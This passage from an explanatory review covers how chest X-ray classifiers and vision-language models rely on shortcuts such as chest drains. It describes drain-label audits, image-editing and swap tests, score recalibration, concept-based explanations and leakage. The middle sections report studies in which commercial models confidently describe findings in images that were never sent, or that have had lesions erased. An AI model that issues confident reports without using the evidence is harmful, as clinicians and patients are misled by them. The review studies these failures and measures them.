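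The drain labels are also unreliable. People had marked the drains in patients with a pneumothorax, but for everyone else the labels came from a detector that Sourget and colleagues had trained on the pneumothorax patients. It labelled 46% of the test films without a pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems far too many. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three with a visible drain were labelled "no drain". That sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but the three errors make the comparison doubtful.

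The probes' confidence began to separate at the 13th of 16 blocks. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a shortcut in one part of the image, such as a drain. But the edge of a collapsed lung is also in one part, so a model that used the right evidence might show the same pattern.

The finding on calibration is more useful. The final probe was overconfident in both groups, and slightly more so in patients without a drain. Pedersen and colleagues added this probe, so the result doesn't apply to MedCLIP as its developers released it. Still, no one could have told from an AUROC above 0.8 that the probabilities were wrong, and a patient with a 7% threshold needs accurate probabilities.

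### Editing a film to see whether the score moves

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more flexible version of the marker swap. Its image generator takes a real chest film and adds a disease the user names, while mostly preserving the rest of the patient's anatomy. If a classifier's pneumonia score rises when the generator adds a hernia, the score probably depends on something other than pneumonia.

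A radiologist and a radiology resident assessed 400 edited films each and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six diseases the researchers kept, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99% of films. The readers saw no real films for comparison, so the 93% figure may be too high.

The researchers then edited normal films and ran four published models on them. In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Even Ark+, the least affected, gave higher scores for all the other findings when the generator had added a lung mass. The models seem to have learned that people with one disease tend to have others. This is often true of hospital patients, but it doesn't help identify which diseases a particular patient has.

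Part of the change may have been correct. The generator enlarged the heart without being instructed to in 35 to 50% of films for most diseases, so a model that detected an enlarged heart in those films was correct.

Cooke and colleagues also used the edited films to train a model. Its AUROC was 3 to 19% higher in internal tests than that of a model trained only on real films from the same collection. At outside hospitals it was 1 to 11% higher for five of the six diseases. But each edited film had only one added disease, and the new model tended to score a second disease too low when it had detected a first. That would be a serious fault when assessing an elderly patient with both pneumonia and heart failure.

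None of these edits involved a drain or a pneumothorax. The same approach could work for drains if a generator could add and remove them convincingly, but someone would first have to suspect that the classifier relies on them, because the method can't identify which features to test.

### Correcting the scores instead of the features

Kina and Petersen used their experiment with drains to test a way of correcting a model's reliance on shortcuts. They note that a shortcut can be statistically sound. If pneumothorax is more common among the training films with drains, a well-calibrated model has to give those films higher scores. But the scores can mislead in settings where the same odds don't apply. In an emergency department, hardly any patients have a drain yet, so the lack of one is almost no evidence about whether a lung has collapsed.

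Their remedy is to adjust the scores as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. Suppose that 75% of the training films with a drain show a pneumothorax, as do 25% of those without. A film without a drain scores 0.4 and a film with one scores 0.6. The film without a drain has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The odds in its training group were 1 to 3, so we multiply by 3 and get odds of 2, a probability of 67%. The film with a drain has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds in its training group were 3 to 1, so we divide by 3 and get odds of 0.5, a probability of 33%. The adjustment reverses the order of the two films without changing the network.

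In the experiment, a similar adjustment raised the AUROC on the difficult pairs from 0.23 to 0.73. It lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on the easy pairs, where the drain had indicated the correct answer. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had encoded real signs of a collapsed lung, but that its final step had relied on the drain instead. An AUROC of 0.73 is still poor for a diagnostic tool, and some of it could come from other shortcuts.

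The adjustment overcorrected two larger models trained on many kinds of medical image. One of them, MedSigLIP, improved from 0.57 to 0.87 on the difficult pairs but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on the easy ones, so it then did better when the drain was misleading.

To use this method, a hospital has to know that drains matter, have enough films with correct drain labels, and know whether each new patient has a drain. The clinician can easily check the last of these by looking. The method also fits the view that tested accuracy is enough, because it makes the probability more suitable for an untreated patient without requiring the model and the clinician to use the same evidence.

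### A clinician and a coding agent

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) at University Hospital Aachen tried to change the evidence a classifier uses. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, clinicians told a coding agent what model they wanted. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the software, trained the model and tried to improve it. One clinician asked for a pneumothorax detector and warned that chest drains might mislead it.

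ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on a small public dataset, and the clinician agreed. The agent then balanced the training films between patients with and without drains, and penalised the pneumothorax model for keeping information that would reveal a drain. The table compares this model with one built without the clinician's warning.

| Measure | Without the warning | With the warning |
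|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with the presence of a drain | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms that were on films with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| Share of missed cases that were on films without a drain | 84% | 32% |
| AUROC without drains, SIIM-ACR films | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| AUROC without drains, VinDr-CXR films | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUROC without drains, Nagoya hospital | 0.701 | 0.898 |

If drains had not affected the model's output, about 16% of the false alarms would have been on films with a drain, so 19% is close to ideal. The last three rows matter most to untreated patients, and they come from collections that the model was not trained on. On the SIIM-ACR films, the brightest point of the model's heat map fell inside the area that experts had marked as the pneumothorax about 18 times as often as chance would predict. A heat map can't establish that the model used the lung edge,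 but this result is some evidence that it was responding to the right part of the chest.

These figures depend on machine-generated drain labels. The detector that produced them was 97.1% accurate on its own test films, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked its labels elsewhere. It was trained on the same annotations as the detector that made the mistakes in the MedCLIP study. Label errors could make the remaining reliance on drains look smaller than it is.

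The agent also wrote a user guide, which shows that the threshold can still be wrong after the model's use of evidence has been corrected. At the default cut-off, the model detects 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without drains, with a specificity of 85%. According to the guide, this setting favours specificity because missing a pneumothorax is worse than raising a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity. For the patient who started with a 20% chance of pneumothorax, a negative result from this model would leave an 8.6% chance, so he should still have his scan. His doctor could at least work this out, because the guide gives separate figures for patients without drains.

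### Shortcuts that nobody has named

The clinician in Aachen knew that classifiers can use drains as a shortcut, as does anyone who has read this literature. But a hospital with a new model needs to find the shortcuts that nobody has written about yet.

Reviewing the errors by hand worked for Oakden-Rayner, but his team also tried a method that needs less insight at the outset. They had a program sort the pneumothorax films into clusters using the network's internal features, without any information about drains, and compared the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few. But when the team tried the same method on X-rays of arms and legs, it failed to separate the groups they already knew to be difficult.

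A later study, *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), used clustering to investigate why pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women. The clusters of errors differed in how many patients had drains, and men and women in the data had drains at different rates. When the researchers balanced the films for drains, the difference in performance between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. An audit by sex alone would have found the difference but might have led people to look for an anatomical explanation.

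Clustering a network's features can miss a kind of film on which the network makes more mistakes, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training tends to make a network discard variation that doesn't help it predict the label. If two kinds of film look alike in the features as a result, clustering won't separate them.

Fel and colleagues automated more of the search. They break a network's activity down into many separate features, automatically pick out suspicious ones, and then train the network not to rely on them. On a set of chest films with a built-in shortcut, this raised accuracy for the worst-affected group to the maximum possible. They knew the shortcut was there, so we can't infer from this result how many unknown shortcuts the method would find in an ordinary hospital archive.

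Someone usually still has to look at a suspicious group of films and work out what they have in common. This is easy when the common feature is a drain, but it took Zech and colleagues some time with the films from Mount Sinai. Their network could tell the emergency department's films from the wards' films every time, and they learned only afterwards that the two used different makes of scanner and that one stored its images with black and white reversed. Finding the common feature might be impossible with race, because nobody knows which features of a film reveal it. A hospital could still compare the model's error rates by race if it had recorded its patients' race.

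## Whether models that describe findings in words have read them from the image

Some newer systems report what an image shows in sentences instead of scores. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that these sentences can be unreliable. Four small open models received the same chest film, which showed a pneumothorax. Two reported the pneumothorax and described the edge of the collapsed lung. The other two reported no pneumothorax, and one of them also described well-expanded lungs and no shift in the middle of the chest. Those two models did not report a pneumothorax on any of the 432 films that had one.

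All four models used the vocabulary of a radiology report correctly, but two of them reached different conclusions from the radiologists. Even the two that answered correctly may not have used the same evidence as radiologists, because a model can learn from written reports that a visible lung edge and a pneumothorax go together.

### Why training may not reward looking

A typical vision-language model of this kind joins an image-processing network to a language model that developers have already trained on huge amounts of text. They then train the combination on images, questions and correct answers. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much this training favours a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. "Loss" is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

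lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with it = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. As an invented example, suppose the question is always "Is there a pneumothorax?" and the film always settles it. If half of the training films show one, the penalty for ignoring the films is 1 bit per question. The penalty falls to 0.47 bits if one film in ten shows one, and to 0.08 bits if one in a hundred does. Training therefore does little to make the model use the film when the disease is rare.

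Ordinary training also contains no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so it doesn't discourage models from answering such questions confidently. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. That image would often show a disease, because people tend to collect images in which something is wrong.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

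In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 200 questions about images, on subjects from chest X-rays to license plates. They sent the questions, with no image attached, to OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and several variants. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described such details without doubt 90 to 100% of the time.

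The researchers call such an answer a mirage. In one, GPT-5 returned a formatted report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist, including the line "No visible pneumothorax." If a patient's film failed to upload, that line could falsely reassure a clinician. Mirages could also cause false alarms. When asked 200 times about each of five kinds of missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall more of its answers named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

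Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. For example, one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% on it with the images would keep two-thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random.

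Researchers took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of chest X-ray questions. On test questions it had not seen, it ranked first, ahead of every frontier model, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Guessing can't explain that score, so the model must have relied on patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options. A top rank on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can read a chest X-ray, although the other ranked models may still have used the images.

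To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When the Stanford team did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on three benchmarks than when they left out the image without comment, so the usual check misses some of these questions. The researchers think the model works in a different mode when it treats an image as present, but they didn't examine its internal workings.

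### Swapping one patient's film for another's

A model that requests a missing film might still answer from learned patterns rather than from the film whenever it receives one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested for this by keeping the question fixed and changing the film.

The researchers ask the model a yes-or-no question about a film, such as whether it shows a pneumothorax, and record the answer. They then substitute another patient's film with the same label. If the first film showed a pneumothorax, so does the second, and the answer should stay the same. Next they substitute a film with the opposite label, which should change the answer. If radiologists have drawn a box around the evidence on a film, the researchers also black out the box and, separately, an area of the same size elsewhere.

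The swap measure uses only questions that the model first answered correctly. It is the share of those answers that change when the film is replaced by one with the opposite label, minus the share that change when the new film has the same label. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the shares are 48.4% and 25.7%, a difference of 22.7 points. A perfect reader would score 100, while a model would score zero if it always gave the same answer or changed its answers equally often whatever the new film showed.

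The audit used 2,548 questions and eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Five received both the film and the question, two received only the question, and one, an image classifier, received only the film. The table shows how often correct answers changed in the six systems that received a film.

| System | Opposite-label film | Same-label film | Marked area hidden | Similar area hidden |
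|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | too few cases | too few cases |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Image classifier | 59.5% | 17.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. When a new film replaced the original, Mistral's answers changed about as often if the label stayed the same as if it was reversed. The other four systems used the film, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new film called for the opposite answer.

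A model that relied on chest drains rather than the right evidence could still pass this test, because the replacement films match the original only in the label.

Hiding the marked area is meant to deal with this, but the results are hard to interpret. Most of the models' correct answers did not change when the area was hidden, but radiologists also kept most of theirs. On 100 films, one radiologist changed 38% of his correct answers, and another changed only 13% of hers. Two radiologists also checked 120 of the boxes used to mark these areas. One judged that only 58 covered the main site of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. An unchanged answer may therefore rest on good evidence outside the box.

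Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. One text-only model scored 55.3% on all the questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on the questions where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes. A high probability assigned to an answer also didn't mean that the answer depended on the marked area. Qwen's probabilities averaged 82% for correct answers that depended on that area and 94% for those that didn't.

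Two radiologists also read 200 films, half with the finding in question and half without. They scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The four systems that used the film answered yes on 40 to 49% of the films without the finding. The radiologists saw larger versions of the films than the systems received, which may explain part of the gap in scores.

The audit included no closed commercial models, so its figures don't apply to the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

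### Tests of the newest models

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested nine commercial vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They took 219 images that showed a lesion, such as a polyp or a breast mass, and used software to paint over it with plausible tissue. As a control, they made the same kind of edit elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone.

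When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with a plain grey picture, none of the nine models reported a finding, and each returned a request for a better image. That is far better than the Stanford result. But the instructions listed this request as an option and the Stanford questions didn't, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the models.

Removing only the lesion was a harder test. The models were correct on 83 to 89% of the images with a lesion, but they still reported a finding on 41 to 62% of the images from which the lesion had been erased. Warning them to be careful, showing them solved examples or giving them more time to reason didn't solve the problem in the three models tested this way.

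Some of these reports may have been right, because the software didn't always remove all the evidence. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The sample is small and only one specialist checked each kind of image, but the result indicates that leftover traces don't explain all the reports. On ordinary images without a lesion, the models reported a lesion 9% to 31% of the time.

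Erasing is a poor test for a pneumothorax because clinicians recognise it partly by the lack of lung markings beyond the lung edge. For that disease, Gurram and colleagues gave three of the models 600 unedited chest films, half of them with a pneumothorax. They scored each model by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.46, GPT-6 Astra 0.38 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.21. If Gemini were equally accurate on films with and without a pneumothorax, it would be right on 73% of each. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which the researchers derived partly by applying rules to radiologists' written statements.

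Another weakness appears when a model receives two images. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest radiographs with computer-generated photographs of patients. In the mismatched pairs, the photograph showed something harmless that resembled a sign of the disease the radiograph suggested. For example, ordinary acne appeared with a radiograph that would fit chickenpox pneumonia.

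GPT-6 Astra described a significant but nonexistent abnormality in 37.5% of cases when shown these photographs alone, and in 57.5% when the radiograph was added. The rate rose from 25% to 45% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 35% to 45% for Gemini 4 Argon, although Gemini's increase could be due to chance. In one case, Claude found no clubbing (a swelling of the fingertips) in a photograph of a hand, then reported early clubbing when the same photograph came with a radiograph suggesting cystic fibrosis. The researchers deliberately chose confusing photographs, so these rates don't apply to everyday practice. The rise is still informative because the photographs were the same both times. If a model reports two findings that support each other, one may have led it to report the other, so a clinician shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

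### Catching unsupported answers

The easiest remedy is to ask the model whether the image suits the question before accepting its answer. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried this on 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, in *Detect Before You Leap*. They paired each question with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, an unrelated image and a black one. With an ordinary prompt, Claude answered 76% of the unsuitable inputs without expressing doubt, and GPT-5.4 answered 97%. When the prompt also asked them to classify the image, they accepted only 15% and 24% of the unsuitable inputs.

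A separate program, which combines the model's own classification with a measure of how well parts of the image match the words of the question, reduced these figures to 8% and 9%. It was weakest on chest X-rays. When trained without any ReXVQA examples and then tested on that benchmark, it accepted about a third of the unsuitable inputs. Its matching measure was no better than chance at distinguishing the right chest film from someone else's. This is unsurprising, since "Is there a pneumothorax?" makes sense for any chest film, so hospitals still have to match films to patients through their records.

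Developers can also train models to refuse when an image doesn't support an answer. Ahmed and colleagues showed ten open models the same questions with valid, blank and wrong images, and trained them to do this. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images, and afterward for 3% to 18%. They stopped inventing answers for blank images, and most of the remaining mirages involved an image of the right kind that was the wrong one for the question. The trained models also refused some valid questions. Four versions of one model, each from a separate training run, wrongly refused between 3.5% and 25% of them, so a developer would have to test each trained version.

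CORAL, a training method in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), instead contrasts each image with a similar-looking one that has a different correct answer. This is closer to telling a skin fold from a lung edge.

Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with lesions erased and on matching control edits. In their main test, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was correct on 85% of the images that had a lesion. On ordinary colonoscopy frames, it was no better than the model they had started from. It also missed the pneumothorax in all 100 new patients who had one. Its first stage of training had included only four images of a pneumothorax, and the right answer to most questions about the condition had been "absent". It would still have scored perfectly on these patients in a test that counted only false reports of erased lesions.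 After the researchers added films from 150 people with a pneumothorax and 150 without to the training data, the model detected the condition in 53 of the 100 patients.

Signs of a mirage may also be visible inside a model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise mirages from the internal activity of two open models, even when an image was present. They suggest that some mirages come from the text alone and others from an internal picture of something that isn't there. If so, removing clues from the wording of questions would prevent only the first kind. This is tentative because they counted an answer as a mirage if the model gave nearly the same one without the image. A model can guess correctly without the image and still find the evidence when it has the image.

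### Talking to a patient about an AI-written finding

Suppose the software writes of the 26-year-old man's film, "No pneumothorax. The lungs are fully expanded." A model can produce both sentences without using the evidence in the film, so the second may not support the first, even though it sounds like a reason for it. The clinician should treat them as a single conclusion and ask how often such conclusions are wrong for patients like him.

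She could start, as before, from a 20% chance of a pneumothorax. If the software detects 73% of cases and correctly clears 73% of people without one, then among 1,000 such patients it will miss 54 cases and clear 584 people correctly. After a negative report, the chance of a pneumothorax is 54/638, or about 8.5%. A patient who would want a CT scan if the chance were above 7% should still have one, however detailed the report is. The answer would change if the model missed fewer cases and raised more false alarms, so she needs both error rates rather than a single accuracy figure.

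If the software reports a pneumothorax, the clinician can look for the lung edge and show it to her patient. They can then discuss a drain or going home based on something they have both seen. If she can't find the edge, asking the software for an explanation won't establish whether the pneumothorax is there, because Asadi and colleagues found that models give equally convincing explanations for images they never received. She needs a radiologist's opinion or another scan before she asks him to choose a treatment.

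She should also check that his film reached the software. If she wants the software to assess a second image, she can submit it separately so that the first can't influence the answer, but she would lose the help a related image sometimes gives.

The hospital can do some of this checking in advance. The swap test needs only labelled films and the model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. The films should come from untreated patients, as with any test meant for this man.

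## Whether concept-based methods can secure agreement

A fluent report can't show which parts of a film a model used, so researchers have tried to connect the numbers inside a model to the findings that clinicians name. A *concept-based explanation* describes a model's output in named human concepts instead of pixels. Some methods look for a concept in an already trained network. Others train a network to predict findings and then calculate the diagnosis from those predictions.

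Both approaches use clinical vocabulary, so agreement in words is easy. Researchers can measure agreement in verdicts by comparing the predicted findings with a radiologist's. Agreement in evidence is harder to establish, because a network can predict the correct finding from the wrong part of the image.

### A direction inside the model

As a network processes an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) showed how to look for a human concept in these numbers. Researchers collect images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images. They record the activations that both sets produce at one layer and train a linear classifier to separate them. The *concept activation vector* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards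 the concept examples.

The researchers then calculate how the model's output for an image would change if its activations moved a tiny distance in that direction:

S = ∇h · v

Here v is the concept vector, and ∇h lists how fast the output changes with each activation. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of images in a class for which S is positive.

In an invented example with only two activations, a radiologist's examples of a visible lung edge give the direction (0.8, 0.6). On one film with a pneumothorax, the output rises by 0.5 per unit of the first activation and falls by 0.2 per unit of the second. The sensitivity S is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, so moving in the lung-edge direction raises the output. On another film with a pneumothorax, the rates are −0.3 and 0.1 and S is −0.18, so the same move lowers it. If S is positive for 70 of 100 films with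 a pneumothorax, the TCAV score is 0.7.

The score does not measure the size of the effect. A concept that raises the output slightly on every film scores 1, while one that raises it a lot on 60% of films and lowers it on the rest scores 0.6.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process with different random images, typically 500 times, and reject a concept if its scores aren't consistently different from 0.5. They also tested the method on networks trained on captioned photographs, removing the captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When fifty people used heat maps instead, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

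Their medical example was a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the network was sensitive to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it was also sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight. The method found a disagreement about evidence that helped explain a known error, but it didn't give her a way to correct the model.

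A concept vector represents whatever its examples have in common, which may not be what their label describes. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs are often pictured in pinstriped suits. If a hospital took its examples of "visible lung edge" from patients already treated with chest drains, the vector would partly represent the drains. A high score could then look like agreement with radiologists when the model was relying on the drain. The hospital could reduce this risk by choosing examples with and without drains, or by training the classifier to separate lung edges from drains directly, which the method allows.

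### Findings first, diagnosis second

A *concept bottleneck model* has the findings built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as two functions in sequence:

findings = g(image), diagnosis = f(findings)

The second function receives only the predicted findings. If a radiologist sees that a "bone spur" is really an artefact, she can correct that value and the model will recalculate its diagnosis. She can't do this with an ordinary network, even if someone has found a direction for bone spurs inside it, because it's unclear how to change the activations so that only the bone spur finding changes.

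Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The model predicted ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grades for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for a standard network, so requiring the model to use named findings didn't reduce its accuracy. When the researchers replaced two of the ten predicted findings with the values radiologists had recorded, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

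The test was a simulation in which no radiologist worked with the model. Radiologists also use the same findings to assign the grade, so correcting the findings gives the model part of the answer. The test does show that the findings affect the model's grade in a useful way, whereas a list of findings printed beside an independent diagnosis would not affect it.

*Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes the opposite test, in which researchers removed the evidence about joint space from a knee-grading system. The system's accuracy fell from 88% to 0% on the most severe cases and from 76% to 19% on cases one grade lower. Surgeons typically consider a knee replacement only for these two grades, so the missing evidence could change a patient's options. The large drop is reassuring because radiologists define the higher grades by loss of joint space. It shows that the grade depends on the system's joint-space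 evidence, but someone would have to check separately that this evidence came from the joint.

High accuracy on findings calls for the same caution. Koh and colleagues note that a model that has learned a misleading correlation can still predict concepts accurately if the test images contain the same correlation. In an experiment with birds, however, they found that bottleneck models gave some protection against such correlations. They pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the best bottleneck models. The researchers attribute the improvement to concepts such as wing colour, which appeared against many backgrounds during training because many species share them.

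### One radiologist's table

The chest X-ray system XpertCausal incorporates a radiologist's knowledge of how diseases produce findings. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built it from 40,083 pairs of an X-ray and its written report. Its 11 findings include "opacities", "enlarged heart" and "absent lung markings", and its six labels are pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), cardiac failure, suspicious malignancy and "no relevant finding".

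One radiologist filled in a table that rates the link between each finding and each label as strong, weak or absent. Of the 66 possible links, 21 are present. Pneumothorax has a strong link to absent lung markings, a weak one to pleural disease, and no others. Training can adjust the strength of the 21 links but can't add new ones.

The links run from disease to finding, because diseases cause the findings that radiologists see. The system combines them with a rule called *noisy-OR*, which treats each disease as an independent chance to produce the finding. There is also a small chance, the leak, that the finding appears for some other reason. (This "leak" is a standard term in such models and has nothing to do with the information leakage discussed below.)

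Suppose the leak for opacities is 0.05, and that pneumonia produces them with a strength of 0.3 and cardiac failure with a strength of 0.2. In a patient with both diseases, opacities are absent only if all three causes fail to produce them:

P(opacities) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.468

With pneumonia alone, the probability would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.335.

The system makes a diagnosis using Bayes' rule. It calculates how likely every combination of diseases is, given the predicted findings and how common the diseases were in the training data. A simplified example uses only pneumothorax and absent lung markings, with a link of 0.7, a leak of 0.05 and a pneumothorax in 10% of patients. The finding appears in 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 71.5% of patients with a pneumothorax and 5% of those without. The probability of a pneumothorax is therefore 0.0715 / (0.0715 + 0.045), or 61%, when the finding is present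 and 3% when it is absent.

Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with three other models. One has the same structure but learns its links without the radiologist's table. The second, XpertXAI, feeds the same predicted findings into a decision tree. The third is an ordinary network that predicts the labels directly from the image.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 |
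| Same structure, no table | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Image-only network | 0.683 | 0.038 |

On average, XpertCausal's probabilities were off by less than one percentage point.

The improvement over the image-only network is large, but that network may have been a weak baseline. Koh and colleagues found only a small difference on knee images, and the older network that Oakden-Rayner examined reached 0.87 for pneumothorax on a different collection. The second row is a better comparison because both models receive the same predicted findings. It suggests the radiologist's table added about 0.03 to the AUROC.

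The table also prevented some strange links. Without it, the model learned a link of 0.46 from pneumothorax to "unremarkable", so under the noisy-OR rule a pneumothorax would make a film look unremarkable at least 46% of the time. It also learned weaker links to "unremarkable" from malignancy and cardiac failure. Rafferty and colleagues suggest that a model without such constraints can pick up correlations specific to its data. One possible source is the wording of reports, since a radiologist may describe a collapsed lung and then call the heart unremarkable.

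XpertCausal's explanations were also closer to the reports than XpertXAI's when limited to a few findings. For a film with a mass at the root of the lung, XpertCausal listed "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum", as the report did, while XpertXAI listed "mass" and "opacities". No radiologist has formally judged whether the explanations are useful, and the researchers haven't tested the system on films from elsewhere.

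The low calibration error also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers balanced the data by removing many films with no relevant finding, which made disease more common in their test set than in the original collection. An emergency department would have to replace the system's disease rates with its own. In the simplified example, if 3% of patients had a pneumothorax instead of 10%, the same finding would imply a probability of 31% instead of 61%. But the hospital can make this correction openly, because the disease rates are a separate part of the calculation.

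### What the table leaves uncontrolled

The radiologist's table determines how the system gets from findings to a diagnosis. An ordinary image network predicts the findings, and the table does not constrain which pixels the network relies on. The network's AUROC for absent lung markings is 0.765.

That network could still predict "absent lung markings" from a chest drain. This is an inference from the design, since Rafferty and colleagues didn't report results for films with and without drains. The rest of the system would then work as designed, but on a wrong finding. In the simplified example, a drain in a patient whose lung had already re-expanded could raise the probability of a pneumothorax from 3% to 61%, and the explanation would read "absent lung markings". A man with a collapsed lung and no drain could get a falsely reassuring 3%.

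This is plausible because of how the system learned its findings. Software took the findings and diagnoses from the reports by searching for phrases chosen by a radiologist. Nobody marked where on the film the lung markings stopped. If reports on treated patients often mention absent markings, the network can predict that finding more accurately by responding to drains. The researchers used only films taken from back to front, usually with the patient standing. This probably excluded many bedside films of patients with drains, but not all of them.

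The protection that Koh and colleagues found with birds would also be weaker here. Many species share a wing colour, but in the radiologist's table only pneumothorax has a strong link to absent lung markings. Films that show this finding will therefore come largely from patients with pneumothorax, many of whom have been treated with a drain. Predicting the finding first does little to separate it from the drain.

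Some of the other "findings" are closer to conclusions than to visible signs. For example, "infection" and "pneumonitis" are two of the findings strongly linked to pneumonia. A clinician who reads "pneumonia, because of infection" learns little about what the software detected on the film.

### Leakage

In one of the knee models, correcting the findings made the diagnosis slightly worse. Koh and colleagues had trained this model to put far more weight on the grade than on the findings. A likely cause is *leakage*, in which a concept score carries information about the diagnosis that isn't part of the concept.

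Concept scores are usually probabilities, and small differences between them can leak extra information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the images and trained a network to give two scores, one for "is a four" and one for "is a five". The true answer to both was always no. A second network then used only these two scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. A 9 may look more like a four than a 0 does, so even a low score for "four" reveals something about the digit.

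The problem was worse when an important concept was missing. In another experiment, the correct answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, but the model had concept scores for only two of them. The true values of those two facts would have allowed an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999 by passing information about the missing fact through the other two scores.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. During training, the model might store information about the spread in its score for the tumour's appearance. A clinician who corrected that score would erase the hidden information without knowing it was there, and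 the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to her correction.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that ordinary tests can miss leakage because it doesn't make a model less accurate. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on a small artificial dataset. Both were about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the final task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model reached the highest task accuracy those concepts allowed, and the other fell 30 percentage points short of it.

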